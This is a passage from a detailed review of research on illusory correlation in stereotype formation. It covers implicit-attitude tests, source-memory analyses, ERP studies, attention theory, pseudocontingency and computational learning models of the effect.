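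The best-supported finding is a slight preference for the larger group when most behaviour is good. The evidence that people believe the minority did more bad things is weaker. In the two large experiments that asked for percentages, volunteers who had read mostly about good acts liked the minority a little less but did not, on average, think it had behaved any worse. Mullen and Johnson's meta-analysis can't settle the matter because it left out ratings of the groups, the measure on which the later evidence is most consistent.

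### Attitudes that people do not state

Someone who says that group B is less likeable may have formed that opinion while reading or only when asked. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities with the Implicit Association Test, in which they infer attitudes from how quickly people sort names and words using two keys. If people are faster when the majority's names share a key with pleasant words than when the minority's names do, researchers interpret this as an automatic preference for the majority.

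Early results conflicted. In 2010 Ratliff and Nosek ran two experiments in which people said they preferred the majority but showed no such preference on an implicit test. Carraro and colleagues then found a very strong preference on the implicit test, which was again stronger in conservatives. In both studies most of the acts were good, so a preference for the majority could have come from familiarity alone.

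Van Dessel and colleagues could distinguish illusory correlation from mere exposure because half of their volunteers had read mostly about bad acts. On the Implicit Association Test, volunteers favoured the majority to about the same degree whether it had behaved mostly well or mostly badly. Mere exposure predicts this result, whereas an illusory correlation would have reversed the preference among those who had read mostly about bad acts.

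Two other tests of automatic attitudes also showed no illusory correlation, but they are weak evidence because their scores were inconsistent. The two halves of one test correlated at only 0.18, and those of the other at slightly below zero. The one exception was in the second experiment, where volunteers who had rated the groups before taking the Implicit Association Test showed a small effect on it. Perhaps rating the groups had led them to form an opinion. The pattern did not appear in the last two experiments.

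### One unusual act by one person

All of these experiments need a few dozen statements to build up unequal frequencies. Jane Risen, Thomas Gilovich and David Dunning argued in 2007 that a single case can be enough if a member of a rare group does something rare. They called this one-shot illusory correlation. *Lesbians* (2008), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, describes their four experiments.

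In the earlier experiments, people read sentences that each paired a group with a behaviour. They spent longer on sentences in which a member of a minority did something odd, and they remembered those sentences better. They were also more likely to explain odd behaviour by the person's group if the person belonged to a minority rather than a larger group.

The last experiment used real groups. People watched an interview with a student, either white or Asian, who kept asking in a pushy way to use the camera. They then saw a picture of someone else, also white or Asian, holding up words with missing letters, such as DE\_\_ND, which could be completed as "depend" or "demand". People who had watched the pushy Asian student were more likely to complete the words in the pushy sense, but only when another Asian person was holding them. When choosing questions for an interview with a stranger, people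 also tended to pick ones about brazenness if the stranger belonged to the minority.

These results, unlike those from the 39 statements, concern real groups and a choice that could affect how someone is treated, but they are less conclusive. Nobody in the video experiment saw a set of cases in which pushiness was equally common in both groups, so the experiment can't show that the association was false. A viewer who has met thousands of white people and few Asian people has some reason to learn more from the Asian student, although one student is very little evidence. People also have prior beliefs about real groups, which Hamilton and Gifford had taken care to exclude. Word completion belongs to a family of priming methods that have a poor record in replications.

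More recent work on faces is consistent with these results, though it did not repeat the experiment. In *Learning Too Much From Too Little*, Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues found that people form false stereotypes about faces after a few examples, and that the stereotypes persist because people do not collect enough further evidence.

### What two invented groups cannot show

Hamilton and Gifford's design is clean because groups A and B have no history, no quarrel with each other and no difference in wealth or power. The same features limit its conclusions. A low opinion of B can show that unequal numbers are enough to tilt a judgment slightly, but not whether any actual stereotype began that way. Real stereotypes are also more specific. People believe that the members of a group are greedy, for example, or good at mathematics, whereas participants who read the statements form only a vague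 sense that one group is nicer than the other.

Exposure is also short, since thirty-nine statements at eight seconds each take about five minutes, and people usually give their opinions immediately afterwards. It is uncertain what would happen after months of contact. In some experiments the association was absent at first, appeared after a moderate number of cases and vanished after more. In others it lasted through extended learning.

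The answers in these experiments also have no practical consequences. The students in Padua and Barcelona took part for course credit, and their answers about group B did not affect anyone's job or housing. An employer making a real decision might examine the evidence more carefully, or less carefully if rushed. A few researchers have used topics closer to real disputes. In *Illusory correlation in the perception of group attitudes*, people read statements from a large and a small town for and against building a nuclear power station, a subject on which they had their own opinions.

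The task may also encourage people to find a difference. An experimenter who presents two groups and then asks for a separate opinion of each seems to imply that they differ. In *Determinants of intergroup differentiation in the illusory correlation task* (1999), the instructions alone led people to expect the groups to differ. In *Illusory correlation as accentuation of actual intercategory difference*, McGarty, Haslam and colleagues (1993) gave people no information about which group had done what, but the usual association still appeared in two experiments, with 83 and 112 participants.

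## Tests of what causes the effect: memory, attention and overall frequencies

Psychologists have proposed at least seven explanations for Hamilton and Gifford's result. Three of them (paired distinctiveness, attention theory and pseudocontingency) make different predictions about what people remember, where they look and how they judge cases they never saw.

Hamilton and Gifford explained the effect with the hypothesis of paired distinctiveness. Minority members and undesirable acts are both rare, so an undesirable act by a minority member stands out for two reasons. According to the hypothesis, readers pay more attention to the act and remember it better, and because it comes to mind easily, they overestimate how often it happened. The hypothesis is doubtful if people remember these acts no better than others, or if the effect appears when nobody has read about such an act.

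Attention theory comes from the psychologist John Kruschke's work on how people learn categories. It holds that readers learn about the larger group first and then look for whatever sets the smaller group apart. They should therefore attend to common acts when they read about the majority and to rare acts when they read about the minority. If they attended to rare acts in both groups, the theory would be wrong.

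A pseudocontingency is an association that people infer from marginal frequencies alone. Readers notice that A is the larger group and that most acts are good, so they associate A with good acts and the smaller group with bad ones, without assessing how often each group is paired with each kind of act. This account would be wrong if people who knew only the totals showed no bias, or if people followed the pairings whenever the pairings and the totals implied opposite associations.

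### Memory for the rare acts

Early evidence from recall and response times supported the distinctiveness explanation. When Hamilton, Dugan and Trolier (1985) asked people to recall as many of the acts as they could, people recalled undesirable acts by minority members more readily than any other kind. Johnson and Mullen's *Evidence for the accessibility of paired distinctiveness in distinctiveness-based illusory correlation* (1994) and a study by McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton the same year found that people were quickest to assign an act to the correct group when it was a rare act by a minority member.

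McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton also extended the hypothesis. An act at the start of the list can't stand out as rare, because the reader doesn't yet know what is rare. They argued that it can become distinctive later, once further statements show how unusual it was, and that people then think about it more. In this version, people don't need to pay special attention to the rare-rare acts at first reading, but they must still remember them better than other acts by the time they judge the groups.

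Bott points out that good recall and fast answers could both be results of the illusory correlation instead of its cause. Someone who has already concluded that group B is worse will think of B's bad acts first and will quickly assign a bad act to B.

### Separating memory from guessing

To find out what causes the effect, researchers need to know how often a correct answer comes from memory and how often from a lucky guess. In *A Source-Monitoring Analysis of Illusory Correlations*, Klauer and Meiser (2000) measured this with a method from memory research. After reading the statements, participants see the acts again without the group, mixed with new acts. They say whether each act is old or new and, if old, which group it came from.

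The model behind the method breaks each answer into steps. A reader recognises an old act with probability D. Having recognised it, the reader remembers its group with probability d and otherwise guesses, choosing the minority with probability g. A reader who doesn't recognise the act may still guess that it is old, with probability b, and must then guess the group as well. The probability of correctly assigning a minority act is therefore

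P(correct) = D × d + D × (1 − d) × g + (1 − D) × b × g

Only the first term reflects memory for the group. The new acts make it possible to estimate the other terms. A reader who wrongly calls a new act old has no group to remember and must guess one, so these guesses provide an estimate of g.

Suppose readers assign 60% of such mistaken undesirable acts to the minority but only 30% of the desirable ones, and that, among the minority acts they recognise, they assign 76% of the undesirable and 58% of the desirable ones correctly. The share of correct answers for recognised acts is d + (1 − d) × g, where d is the probability of remembering the group and g is the probability of guessing the minority, here 0.60 or 0.30. Solving for d gives 0.40 for both kinds of act, so the whole difference comes from guessing, although it looks like better memory for the rare-rare acts.

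Real data look much like this. Klauer and Meiser found no difference between the groups in how well people recognised acts or remembered which group had performed them. Across both groups, memory did differ between desirable and undesirable acts. When people had forgotten the group, they guessed the majority more often for a desirable act than for an undesirable one. Bulli and Primi (2006), in *Illusory correlation and cognitive processes*, applied the same model to children and also traced the effect to guessing.

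This is strong evidence against enhanced memory as the cause, but it does not show that guessing is the cause. People who guess that a good act was A's must already have some idea that A is the better group, and how they formed that impression still needs explaining. Bott confirmed the link between guesses and impressions, finding that people who rated group A more favourably were also more likely to guess A for desirable acts and less likely to guess it for undesirable ones. Their memory was unrelated to their ratings.

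### A test with brain recordings

Questions asked after the reading can only test attention indirectly. In *The effect of shared distinctiveness on source memory*, Weigl, Pham and colleagues (2020) therefore recorded brain activity while people read. They focused on the P300, an electrical wave that peaks about half a second after a word appears. The wave is larger for unexpected events, and a larger wave predicts better memory for the word.

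Forty students studied ten lists of 36 words. Two thirds of the words were positive, and two thirds were in one colour, either purple or orange. Negative words in the rarer colour therefore corresponded to the minority's bad acts. The students later estimated that 39% of the words in the common colour and 46% of those in the rare colour had been negative. The true figure was 33% for both, so the students formed a small illusory correlation.

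The rare colour produced a larger P300. If two kinds of rarity reinforce each other, negative words in that colour should have raised it further, but they didn't. The students also remembered colour about equally well for the two sources. Contrary to the earlier studies, correct answers at the test were slower for negative words in the rare colour than for positive ones. How well a student remembered the colours didn't predict how strong that student's illusory correlation was.

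Weigl and colleagues found that memory was somewhat better for positive words in the common colour and for negative words in the rare one. Among the most emotionally intense words, the P300 showed a similar pattern. Paired distinctiveness explains only half of this pattern, while attention theory explains all of it. However, Weigl and colleagues turned to attention theory only after seeing the results, and they call that interpretation preliminary.

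The experiment is a limited test of distinctiveness. Coloured words are very different from people and groups, and the three less common combinations together had 200 words, against 160 positive words in the common colour, so students saw an unusual combination more often than the common one. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, the same laboratory had found better memory for the minority's negative acts than for its positive ones, even after correcting for guessing, and memory did predict the illusory correlation. There is therefore some evidence for a memory advantage, but the advantage is unreliable.

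### Groups without a rare-rare case

A group with no undesirable acts provides a more direct test, because nobody can have a special memory of an act that never appeared. In the four-group experiment described earlier, from Van Rooy, Vanhoomissen and Van Overwalle's *Illusory correlation, group size and memory*, the smallest group, D, had no undesirable acts. According to Weigl and colleagues, the illusory correlation did not depend on whether the smallest group had any.

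A second study by Van Rooy and colleagues, with 43 people, shows why the memory findings have been so confusing. Participants remembered negative acts and the acts of smaller groups better on some measures. But how well each person remembered the acts was unrelated to the pattern of that person's judgments. People can therefore remember rare acts better without this causing them to think less of the smaller group.

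The psychologist Klaus Fiedler, working with Armbruster, reported in 1994 that the effect becomes stronger when experimenters split the groups into subgroups. Splitting leaves the acts unchanged but puts fewer in each subgroup. Fiedler explains illusory correlation by arguing that people lose information, so their estimates move towards the middle, and move furthest where they have seen the fewest cases. On this account, splitting should strengthen the effect. But splitting also makes each subgroup rarer and so more distinctive, so the result fits Fiedler's account but does not rule out Hamilton and Gifford's.

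### Attention to what sets the second group apart

Kruschke developed attention theory to explain a puzzle in how people learn to diagnose diseases. In experiments that Medin and Edelson introduced in 1988, people learn about two diseases from invented patients, and one disease is three times as common as the other. For example, every patient has a rash, but those with the common disease also have a headache, and those with the rare disease also have a stomachache. When a new patient has only a rash, people tend to choose the common disease. But when a patient has both a headache and a stomachache, they tend to choose the rare one, even though it is less frequent.

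On Kruschke's account, people learn the common disease first and take both the rash and the headache as its signs. When they then see the first patients with the rare disease, the rash leads them to the wrong diagnosis, so they shift their attention to the stomachache. As a result, they associate the stomachache with the rare disease more strongly than they associate the headache with the common one.

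In 2009 Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues proposed in *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation* that the same thing happens with groups. Readers first form a good impression of group A from its many good acts. B's good acts can't distinguish it from A, so readers concentrate on B's bad ones. This can happen even if the groups don't really differ, as long as readers learn about one before the other.

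The first of their five experiments replaced symptoms with personality traits. In each pair of groups, the majority and minority shared one trait, and each also had a trait of its own. When a new person had both groups' distinguishing traits, students placed that person in the minority 51% of the time and in the majority 35%, even though the majority was three times as large.

In their second experiment, Sherman and colleagues used two unrelated traits to avoid an ambiguity in the standard task. Good and bad are opposite ends of one scale, so a higher rating for A could mean that A seems especially good or that B seems especially bad. For some of the 55 students, group A had 16 intelligent and 8 friendly members, while group B had 8 intelligent and 4 friendly members. On a ten-point scale, students rated A higher on the common trait (7.4 against 6.9) and B higher on the rare trait (6.4 against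 5.8). They also placed 51% of the people with the rare trait in group B, against 42% of those with the common trait. The true share was a third for both traits.

Sherman and colleagues compared their theory with five older explanations and argued that none of the five can account for this result. Pseudocontingency accounts for it easily, because the larger group is paired with the more common trait and the smaller group with the rarer one. It also accounts for part of the third experiment, which combined the first two designs. In that part, students assigned new people with the rare trait to the minority 57% of the time and to the majority 36% of the time, although twice as many majority members had shown it.

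The fourth experiment tested a prediction unique to attention theory, that people associate a minority with its trait more strongly than they associate a majority with its own. This time the groups really differed, with the common trait appearing in 24 statements about A and 12 about B, and the rare trait in 3 about A and 6 about B. The 73 students rated B 1.18 points above A on the rare trait but A only 0.67 points above B on the common one. When a new person showed both traits, they assigned the person to B 58% of the time.

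Sherman and colleagues treat the two links as equally strong in the evidence, because each group had twice as many cases of its trait as the other group did. Relative to group size, however, the rare trait is the better clue. It described 33% of B and 11% of A, a ratio of 3 to 1, while the common trait described 89% of A and 67% of B, a ratio of only 1.33 to 1. If the two traits count as independent clues, Bayes' rule gives

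odds of A against B = (27/18) × 1.33 ÷ 3 = 0.67

which is a 60% chance that the person belongs to B. Sherman and colleagues caution that any correct answer depends on extra assumptions about how the sample arose. Still, students who had attended to everything equally could have had good reason to choose B. The difference in the ratings is harder to explain this way, although A's rating on the common trait was already 8.9 out of 10, which left little room for a larger gap.

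The fifth experiment tested attention directly. After reading some statements one at a time, 66 students saw two acts side by side for five seconds, both by members of the same group, one showing the common trait and one the rare trait. An X appeared next to one of the acts, and the students pressed a button to show which side it was on. People respond faster on the side they are already looking at. For group A, the students responded faster when the X was beside the common trait (910 milliseconds) than when it was beside the rare one (976). For group B, they responded faster when it was beside the rare trait (916 milliseconds) than the common one (993).

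These response times are the best direct evidence for the theory, but the interaction was only at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The display also forced students to choose between two acts, which the standard task does not. When Stroessner, Hamilton and Mackie timed people reading single statements in 1992, people spent longest on the minority's rare acts, as both distinctiveness and attention theory predict. But they also spent slightly longer on the majority's rare acts than on its common ones, which goes against attention theory.

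Kutzner and Fiedler (2015), in *No correlation, no evidence for attention shift in category learning*, raised a broader objection. According to Weigl and colleagues, Kutzner and Fiedler fitted computational models to four illusory correlation experiments, and models without an attention shift fitted the data as well as models with one. Shifting attention probably helps people tell apart categories that share some features, but there is much less reason to think it produces the bias in the 39 statements.

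### Judging from the totals

In Hamilton and Gifford's design, the pairings of group and behavior show no correlation, so they do not counteract any tendency to judge by overall frequencies. A harder test uses pairings whose correlation is the opposite of what the overall frequencies suggest. Bott used 48 statements about members of two groups who lived in two towns.

| | Group A, Town X | Group B, Town X | Group A, Town Y | Group B, Town Y |
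|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable acts | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Undesirable acts | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Share desirable | 67% | 100% | 0% | 33% |

In both towns, the share of desirable acts was 33 percentage points higher for group B than for group A. Across the two towns combined, each group had 12 desirable acts out of 24, so group A was not the better group whether the acts are counted by town or in total.

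In Town X, however, most people belong to A and most acts are good, so the totals link A with good. In Town Y, most people belong to B and most acts are bad, so the totals link B with bad. Readers' guesses followed these totals. When they had forgotten who did something, they were more likely to guess A for a good act than for a bad one in both towns. In Town X, this favoured a majority that had committed six bad acts over a minority that had committed none. Paired distinctiveness can't explain the result in Town X, because there was no bad act by a member of B to remember.

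The town with more members of A also has more good acts, so readers could be comparing towns instead of using the totals within each. *Contingency inferences from base rates* (Pivecka, Ingendahl and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Vogel and colleagues that removed this pattern. For each of four diseases, people saw which of two treatments 12 patients had received and whether each patient's health improved. Across diseases, a treatment's frequency had no relation to how often patients improved. Within each disease, the treatment that the totals favoured was the less effective of the two. People still judged the frequent treatment more likely to produce the frequent outcome.

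In an example from Pivecka and colleagues, six of nine patients recovered after treatment X, and all three patients recovered after treatment Y. Y did better, but X can seem more effective because X and recovery were both frequent. Two totals are much easier to track than four kinds of pair, and the totals do limit which associations are possible. Bott develops this idea into a Bayesian model of the judgment.

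### Guesses without any pairs to remember

If people judge by totals, the bias should appear as soon as they know which group is larger and which kind of act is more common. In *Illusory correlations revisited*, Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder tested this with statements that each described an act without naming the group. Participants knew that group A was larger than group B. After each statement, they guessed the group, learned the right answer and earned three cents if they were correct. Three quarters of both the good and the bad acts belonged to A.

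People assigned 76% of the good acts to A but only 56% of the bad ones. Within the first 12 statements, they were already assigning A 71% of the good acts and 42% of the bad ones, when most of them could have seen at most one bad act by a member of B. Afterwards they estimated that 58% of B's acts and 39% of A's had been bad, although the true share was a third for both. Comparison participants, who read the usual statements that named the group, estimated 46% for B and 44% for A, so the standard effect did not appear. Eder and colleagues suspect that guessing had made the other participants more aware of the unequal totals.

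Their third experiment removed almost all the pairs. Forty-two students formed a first impression from 12 statements, six about each group, with the same mix of good and bad acts for both. They then learned that B was much smaller and guessed the group for 48 more acts, without being told whether they were right. When good acts were common, the students assigned 66% of the good acts and 40% of the bad ones to A, and later estimated that 65% of B's acts and 43% of A's had been bad. When bad acts were common, the pattern reversed, and they estimated that 49% of B's acts and 65% of A's had been bad.

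Unequal totals are therefore enough to produce the effect. This doesn't prove that people ignore pairs they can see, since anyone who has to guess without information must use some rule. The two towns provide part of the missing evidence, because people could see the pairs in that case and still made judgments that contradicted them. The two experiments by McGarty, Haslam and colleagues described earlier also provide part of it. Nobody in them was paid to guess, and the association appeared without any information about which group had done what.

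Eder and colleagues found a stronger effect in people with less working memory or with a second task to do, which may show what makes people fall back on totals. The link with working memory was modest and held for the estimates at the end but not for the guesses along the way. The second task, tapping a button in response to irregular beeps, widened the gap in estimated bad acts from 10 points (51% for B and 41% for A) to 24 (57% and 33%).

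The result is consistent with pseudocontingency, since people with less spare capacity would plausibly rely on the simpler totals. But it is also consistent with any explanation based on imperfect learning, because these all predict more bias when learning is harder. However, other experiments have found that extra mental load weakens the effect, and Bott found no evidence that tests of reasoning, numerical skill or memory predict who guesses in line with the totals.

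### What the totals leave unexplained

Pseudocontingency has the best support as an explanation of the standard effect. It is the only one of the three that predicts a bias when people see no rare-rare case, when they see hardly any pairs, and when the pairs contradict the totals. If people work out an answer from the totals only when asked, it also fits Van Dessel and colleagues' finding that the preference appears when people state an opinion but not on tests of automatic attitudes. They interpret their results as evidence of a bias in expressing beliefs, not in learning them.

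Weigl and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs that is hard to explain by overall frequencies. An illusory correlation appeared even though positive and negative items were equally common, so people should not have linked either kind to the larger group. They may have drawn on their experience outside the laboratory, where bad behaviour is rarer than good, but that would mean frequencies outside the experiment also matter. Attention theory has the same difficulty, since people would not learn either kind of item first.

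Attention theory remains the best explanation of the diagnosis puzzle and its equivalent with groups, in which people give more weight to a minority's distinguishing trait than to the majority's greater numbers. Overall frequencies alone predict the opposite choice. The groups in this case really do differ, however, so the result may explain how people exaggerate a real difference better than it explains how they come to see one that doesn't exist.

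Distinctiveness still contributes to the effect when an act matters to the reader or happens only once. In *Illusory correlation in the perception of group attitudes*, the study of two towns' opinions on a nuclear power station, the effect was stronger when the rarer opinion was the reader's own, and stronger still among readers with more extreme views. The proportions of opinions were the same in both towns, so something about the statements themselves had added to the effect. In the one-shot experiments, people spent longer reading about a minority member's odd behaviour and remembered it better, even though a single sentence gave them no series of acts to total.

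## Simulated learners that produce the effect

On the distinctiveness, attention theory and pseudocontingency accounts, readers treat rare or frequent things in a special way. A simpler explanation may be that readers treat all 39 statements alike and learn less about the smaller group because they see fewer statements about it. Several psychologists have written computer programs that learn this way, and the programs score the majority higher than the minority.

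### Information loss

In Fiedler's 1991 explanation, known as information loss, everyone who reads the statements forgets or garbles some of them, but they need not forget the minority's acts at a higher rate. A reader has 26 chances to learn that group A mostly behaves well and only 13 to learn the same about group B, so the losses obscure A's good record less. Eder and colleagues point out that the two groups would look equally good if learning and memory were perfect.

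Losing information does not produce the effect by itself, however. Someone who forgets half the statements at random and reports the share of good acts among the rest will be right on average about both groups, though their estimates for B will vary more. Misremembering one act in ten as its opposite would lower the reported share from 69% to 65% for both groups. The explanation also needs a step that turns weaker evidence about B into a more moderate opinion of B.

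Eliot Smith's 1991 simulation used a memory model that Hintzman had published in 1986. In that model, each case leaves its own trace in memory, and people form a general impression only when they need one. Kutzner explains in *Pseudocontingencies* (2009) how this works for groups. Each statement about a group member's act leaves a trace, with one part for the group and another for whether the act was good or bad. Random errors damage these traces. To judge group A, the program retrieves the traces labeled A and averages their good-or-bad parts. It then correlates this average, called the echo, with the pattern for a purely good act. The higher the correlation, the more favorably the program rates the group.

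A simplified version shows why the larger group gains. Score each good act +1 and each bad act −1. The average is (18 − 8)/26 for the majority and (9 − 4)/13 for the minority, and both equal 0.385. Suppose that the pattern for a bad act is the exact opposite of the pattern for a good one, and that the errors in each trace have a standard deviation of s. Averaging over n traces reduces the errors to s/√n, so

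correlation = 0.385 / √(0.385² + s²/n)

If s is 2, the correlation is 0.70 for the majority's 26 traces and 0.57 for the 13 traces of the minority, group B. The two echoes contain the same signal, but B's contains more noise, which weakens the correlation. When most acts are bad, both correlations are negative and B's is closer to zero, so B gets the better rating, as it did in Hamilton and Gifford's second experiment.

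### Learning from errors

A program can also produce the effect without storing any single case. It keeps one running score for each group and corrects it after every statement about that group, using a formula called the delta rule:

new score = old score + rate × (outcome − old score)

The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what happened and what the score predicted. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner made this kind of learning famous in 1972 with a model of how animals learn to associate a signal with food or a shock.

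With a learning rate of 0.05 and both groups starting at 0, a first good act raises a group's score to 0.05, and a second raises it to 0.0975. If the third act is bad, the error is −1.0975 and the score falls to about 0.043. The bad act moved the score further than either good act because it was less expected, but the rule is the same for both groups, so a bad act by a member of B gets no extra weight.

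On average, each case removes 5% of the remaining distance between the score and the true average. After n cases the expected score is therefore

0.385 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Cases seen (majority, minority) | Majority's score | Minority's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | 0.102 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| 26, 13 | 0.283 | 0.187 | 0.096 |
| 52, 26 | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.075 |
| 260, 130 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.0005 |

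The gap grows at first and then closes. At a rate of 0.05, it is widest when the minority has had 13 or 14 cases, about the size of the minority in the classic experiment. Expressed as shares of good acts, the scores after 39 statements are 64% for the majority and 59% for the minority, while Hamilton and Gifford's readers gave 66% and 56%. The rate is only an example, so the rough agreement in size means little.

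The gap between the groups depends on the starting value. Starting at zero amounts to assuming that an unfamiliar group behaves well half the time, and the minority's score stays closer to that assumption because fewer cases have moved it. Statisticians call this pull towards a default value "shrinkage". A program that started at 0.385 would show no gap on average at any stage. One that started at +1, which amounts to assuming that everybody always behaves well, would rate the minority higher after the same 39 statements, at 0.70 against 0.55. The delta rule therefore disfavours small groups only when good behaviour is more common than the starting value implies.

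The rule can produce the effect without any rare acts by the rare group, so the experiment with four groups, the smallest of which had two good acts and no bad ones, is a fair test of it. With the same rate and starting value, the rule estimates the share of good acts at 62%, 58%, 54% and 55%, from the largest group to the smallest. According to Costello and Watts, people's answers implied 62%, 53%, 53% and 62%. Despite the smallest group's perfect record, neither the rule nor people rated it above the largest group, but people rated it higher than the rule does.

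### A network that also remembers single acts

*A Recurrent Connectionist Model of Group Biases* (Van Rooy, Van Overwalle and colleagues, 2003) builds the delta rule into a network, a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The network has a unit for each group, one for good acts, one for bad acts and one for each statement, such as one about helping an old lady across the street. Each statement switches on the matching units. The program compares the activity each unit receives from the others with the unit's actual state, and adjusts the connections to reduce the difference.

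Van Rooy and colleagues gave the network 18 statements: 8 good and 4 bad about group A, and 4 good and 2 bad about group B. They ran it through 50 random orders, each representing one participant, with a learning rate of 0.15 and all connections starting at zero. They rated each group by switching on its unit and subtracting the activity reaching the "bad" unit from the activity reaching the "good" unit. Group A scored reliably higher than group B.

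In Van Rooy and colleagues' graph, the simulated ratings match people's liking for the two groups perfectly, but they say this is no achievement. They had rescaled the network's output to fit two human averages, and a straight line can always pass through two points. The run establishes only the direction of the difference between the groups.

The network also keeps a better record of rare acts. The connections leading into a group's unit compete, because learning slows as together they come to predict the group fully. In one illustration, the connection from "good" to A reached 0.74, leaving 0.26 for everything else, while the connection from "good" to B reached only 0.51, leaving 0.49. Single statements about B can therefore form stronger links with their group. Bad acts have the same advantage over good ones, but bad acts by B get no additional advantage from being rare in both ways. Van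 Rooy and colleagues consider this an improvement on the models of Smith and Fiedler, which have no such competition. The improvement matters less than it seemed to in 2003, since studies that separate memory from guessing have not reliably found better memory for the minority's acts.

The same network also produces expectation-based illusory correlations if it first gets a little training. In Hamilton and Rose's experiment with occupations, readers estimated that "perfectionist" and "serious" had described accountants 2.7 times on average, when the true number was 2. To model the stereotype, Van Rooy and colleagues first gave the network five cases in which a trait went with its stereotyped occupation, so the connection between the two started above zero. They then gave it a balanced set, which did not undo the earlier learning.

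### The trouble with the rare outcome

Smith's program is an exemplar model, which builds judgments from stored cases. Fiedler published his own version, BIAS, in 1996. In 1999 Michael Dougherty, Charles Gettys and Eve Ogden extended Hintzman's model to likelihood judgments in general, as MINERVA-DM. In BIAS and MINERVA-DM, as in Smith's program, many noisy traces give a more reliable answer than a few.

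More traces should, however, make every association with the majority clearer, including its association with the rare outcome. This doesn't show in the simplified formula, which treats "bad" as the exact opposite of "good". If the two are unrelated patterns and all else is equal, A's echo correlates at 0.81 with the good pattern and 0.36 with the bad one, while B's correlates at 0.74 and 0.33. The difference between good and bad still favours A, so the program's overall impression matches people's. But the program links the rare outcome more strongly with the majority, whereas people link it with the minority.

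Students in Sherman and colleagues' study also rated the smaller group higher on the rarer of two traits, even though the traits were not opposites. An exemplar model that judges each trait by the strength of the matching memories would instead rate the larger group higher. The network of Van Rooy and colleagues has the same problem, because the majority has the stronger connection to both good and bad acts. These models produce the standard result by subtracting one outcome from the other, and nobody has shown that people do this.

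### Hundreds of cases instead of 39

If incomplete learning causes the effect, more learning should remove it. In *Making the illusory correlation effect appear and then disappear*, Murphy, Schmeer and colleagues (2011) ran two experiments that tracked people's judgments of two invented groups during training. The effect rose and then fell, as the delta rule predicts. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky wrote in *The full moon and my toddler*, a Psychonomic Society piece for general readers, that even strong illusory correlations disappear with additional training.

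However, Kutzner, Vogel and colleagues (2011), in *A robust classic*, reported an experiment with 320 observations in which the effect lasted to the end. Rewarding and punishing people for the predictions they made from their stereotype did not remove it either.

Kutzner's dissertation describes a series of three experiments in which people heard one of two tones on each of 160 or 320 trials and pressed one of two keys. One tone was three times as common as the other. The same key was correct 75% of the time after either tone, and people won or lost three cents on each answer. Even at the end of training, they chose the better key less often after the rare tone than after the common one, which cost them money. In the last experiment, this difference was no smaller in the second half than in the first. A second series replaced the tones with members of an orange and a purple group, and the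 keys with good and bad behaviour. People preferred the majority group when good behaviour was common and the minority group when bad behaviour was common.

With 320 cases split in this way and a learning rate of 0.05, the delta rule leaves a gap of less than 0.01. A lower rate would make the gap last longer, but no single rate fits both the standard experiment, which has 39 statements, and a much longer one. In *Illusory correlations on the long run*, Weigl found an illusory correlation between symbols and tones after 1,500 cases, about 500 of them with the rarer symbol. A rate of about 0.0014 would make the gap widest at 500 minority cases, but it would produce almost no gap after 39 statements.

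A little forgetting does fit both. Suppose that both scores also fade by 1% after every statement, whichever group it is about. New cases replenish the majority's score twice as often, so at a rate of 0.05 the scores settle at averages of about 0.30 and 0.24, however long the training lasts. Forgetting also resolves a disagreement over Smith's model. Kutzner and colleagues list it among the accounts that predict a lasting effect, whereas the dissertation argues that the effect should fade in this model too, because both groups' correlations approach 1 as traces accumulate. In the simplified version, ten times as many cases would bring the correlations to 0.95 and 0.91. But if old traces fade as new ones arrive, the program's judgments always rest on a recent sample with fewer minority cases, so the effect lasts.

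The effect should also persist if people judge from overall frequencies, which stay as unequal after 320 cases as after 39. Kutzner prefers this explanation.

### Repeated questions and a useless drug

The two 2011 papers may conflict because Murphy and colleagues asked participants for their opinion every few trials, while Kutzner and colleagues asked only at the end. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, noticed this difference and tested its effect on a related error, the causal illusion, in which people believe that one thing causes another when it has no effect.

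In the experiment, 150 psychology students saw the records of patients with an invented disease, predicted whether each would recover and then learned the outcome. In every block of 48 patients, 27 of the 36 who took a drug recovered, as did 9 of the 12 who took nothing. The recovery rate was 75% either way, so the drug had no effect. Half of the students rated the drug after every 48 patients, and the others rated it once, after 288.

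The two groups' first ratings were about the same, even though one group had seen six times as many patients by then, so the extra evidence had not weakened the illusion. After all 288 patients, students answering for the first time rated the drug's effectiveness at 55 out of 100, while those who had already answered five times rated it at 44. The repeated questions also asked how many patients would recover without the drug, and these estimates rose over the experiment. Barberia and colleagues suggest that the questions drew students' attention to the relevant comparison, between recovery with the drug and recovery without it.

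This reconciliation is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated. The difference between 55 and 44 is statistically significant but modest, and the students with 44 still believed in the drug to some extent, whereas the effect disappeared in Murphy and colleagues' experiments. People also expect drugs to work but have no such expectation about groups A and B. A direct test would give people several hundred statements about two invented groups and vary only how often they rate them.

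### What a working simulation proves

A program that reproduces the effect shows that its mechanism is sufficient to produce it. Programs based on noisy memory traces, a running score or a network of connections all rate the majority higher when good acts are common, and none of them has to give rare events extra weight. This refutes the argument that people must be paying extra attention to the minority's bad acts because nothing else could explain their judgments. But because all three mechanisms produce the same result, it can't show which of them people use, if any.

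It also doesn't show that people treat all cases alike. Lewandowsky describes experiments by Liu and Luhmann in which people learned about a medication and a disease while also sorting tones. They responded to the tones more slowly during the rare combinations than during the common ones, so the rare cases seemed to take more thought.

The guesses of Barberia and colleagues' students about the useless drug pose a more specific problem for the learning simulations. During the first 48 patients, students predicted recovery for 82% of those who took the drug and 50% of those who did not. During the last 48 of 288, the figures were 86% and 73%. The gap shrank from 32 points to 13, much as error-correction learning predicts, but the students' ratings of the drug did not fall. If unequal learning were the whole cause, the ratings should have fallen as the predictions improved. Van Dessel and colleagues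 found a similar split between stated opinions and automatic attitudes.

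## Mathematical arguments over whether the judgment is a mistake

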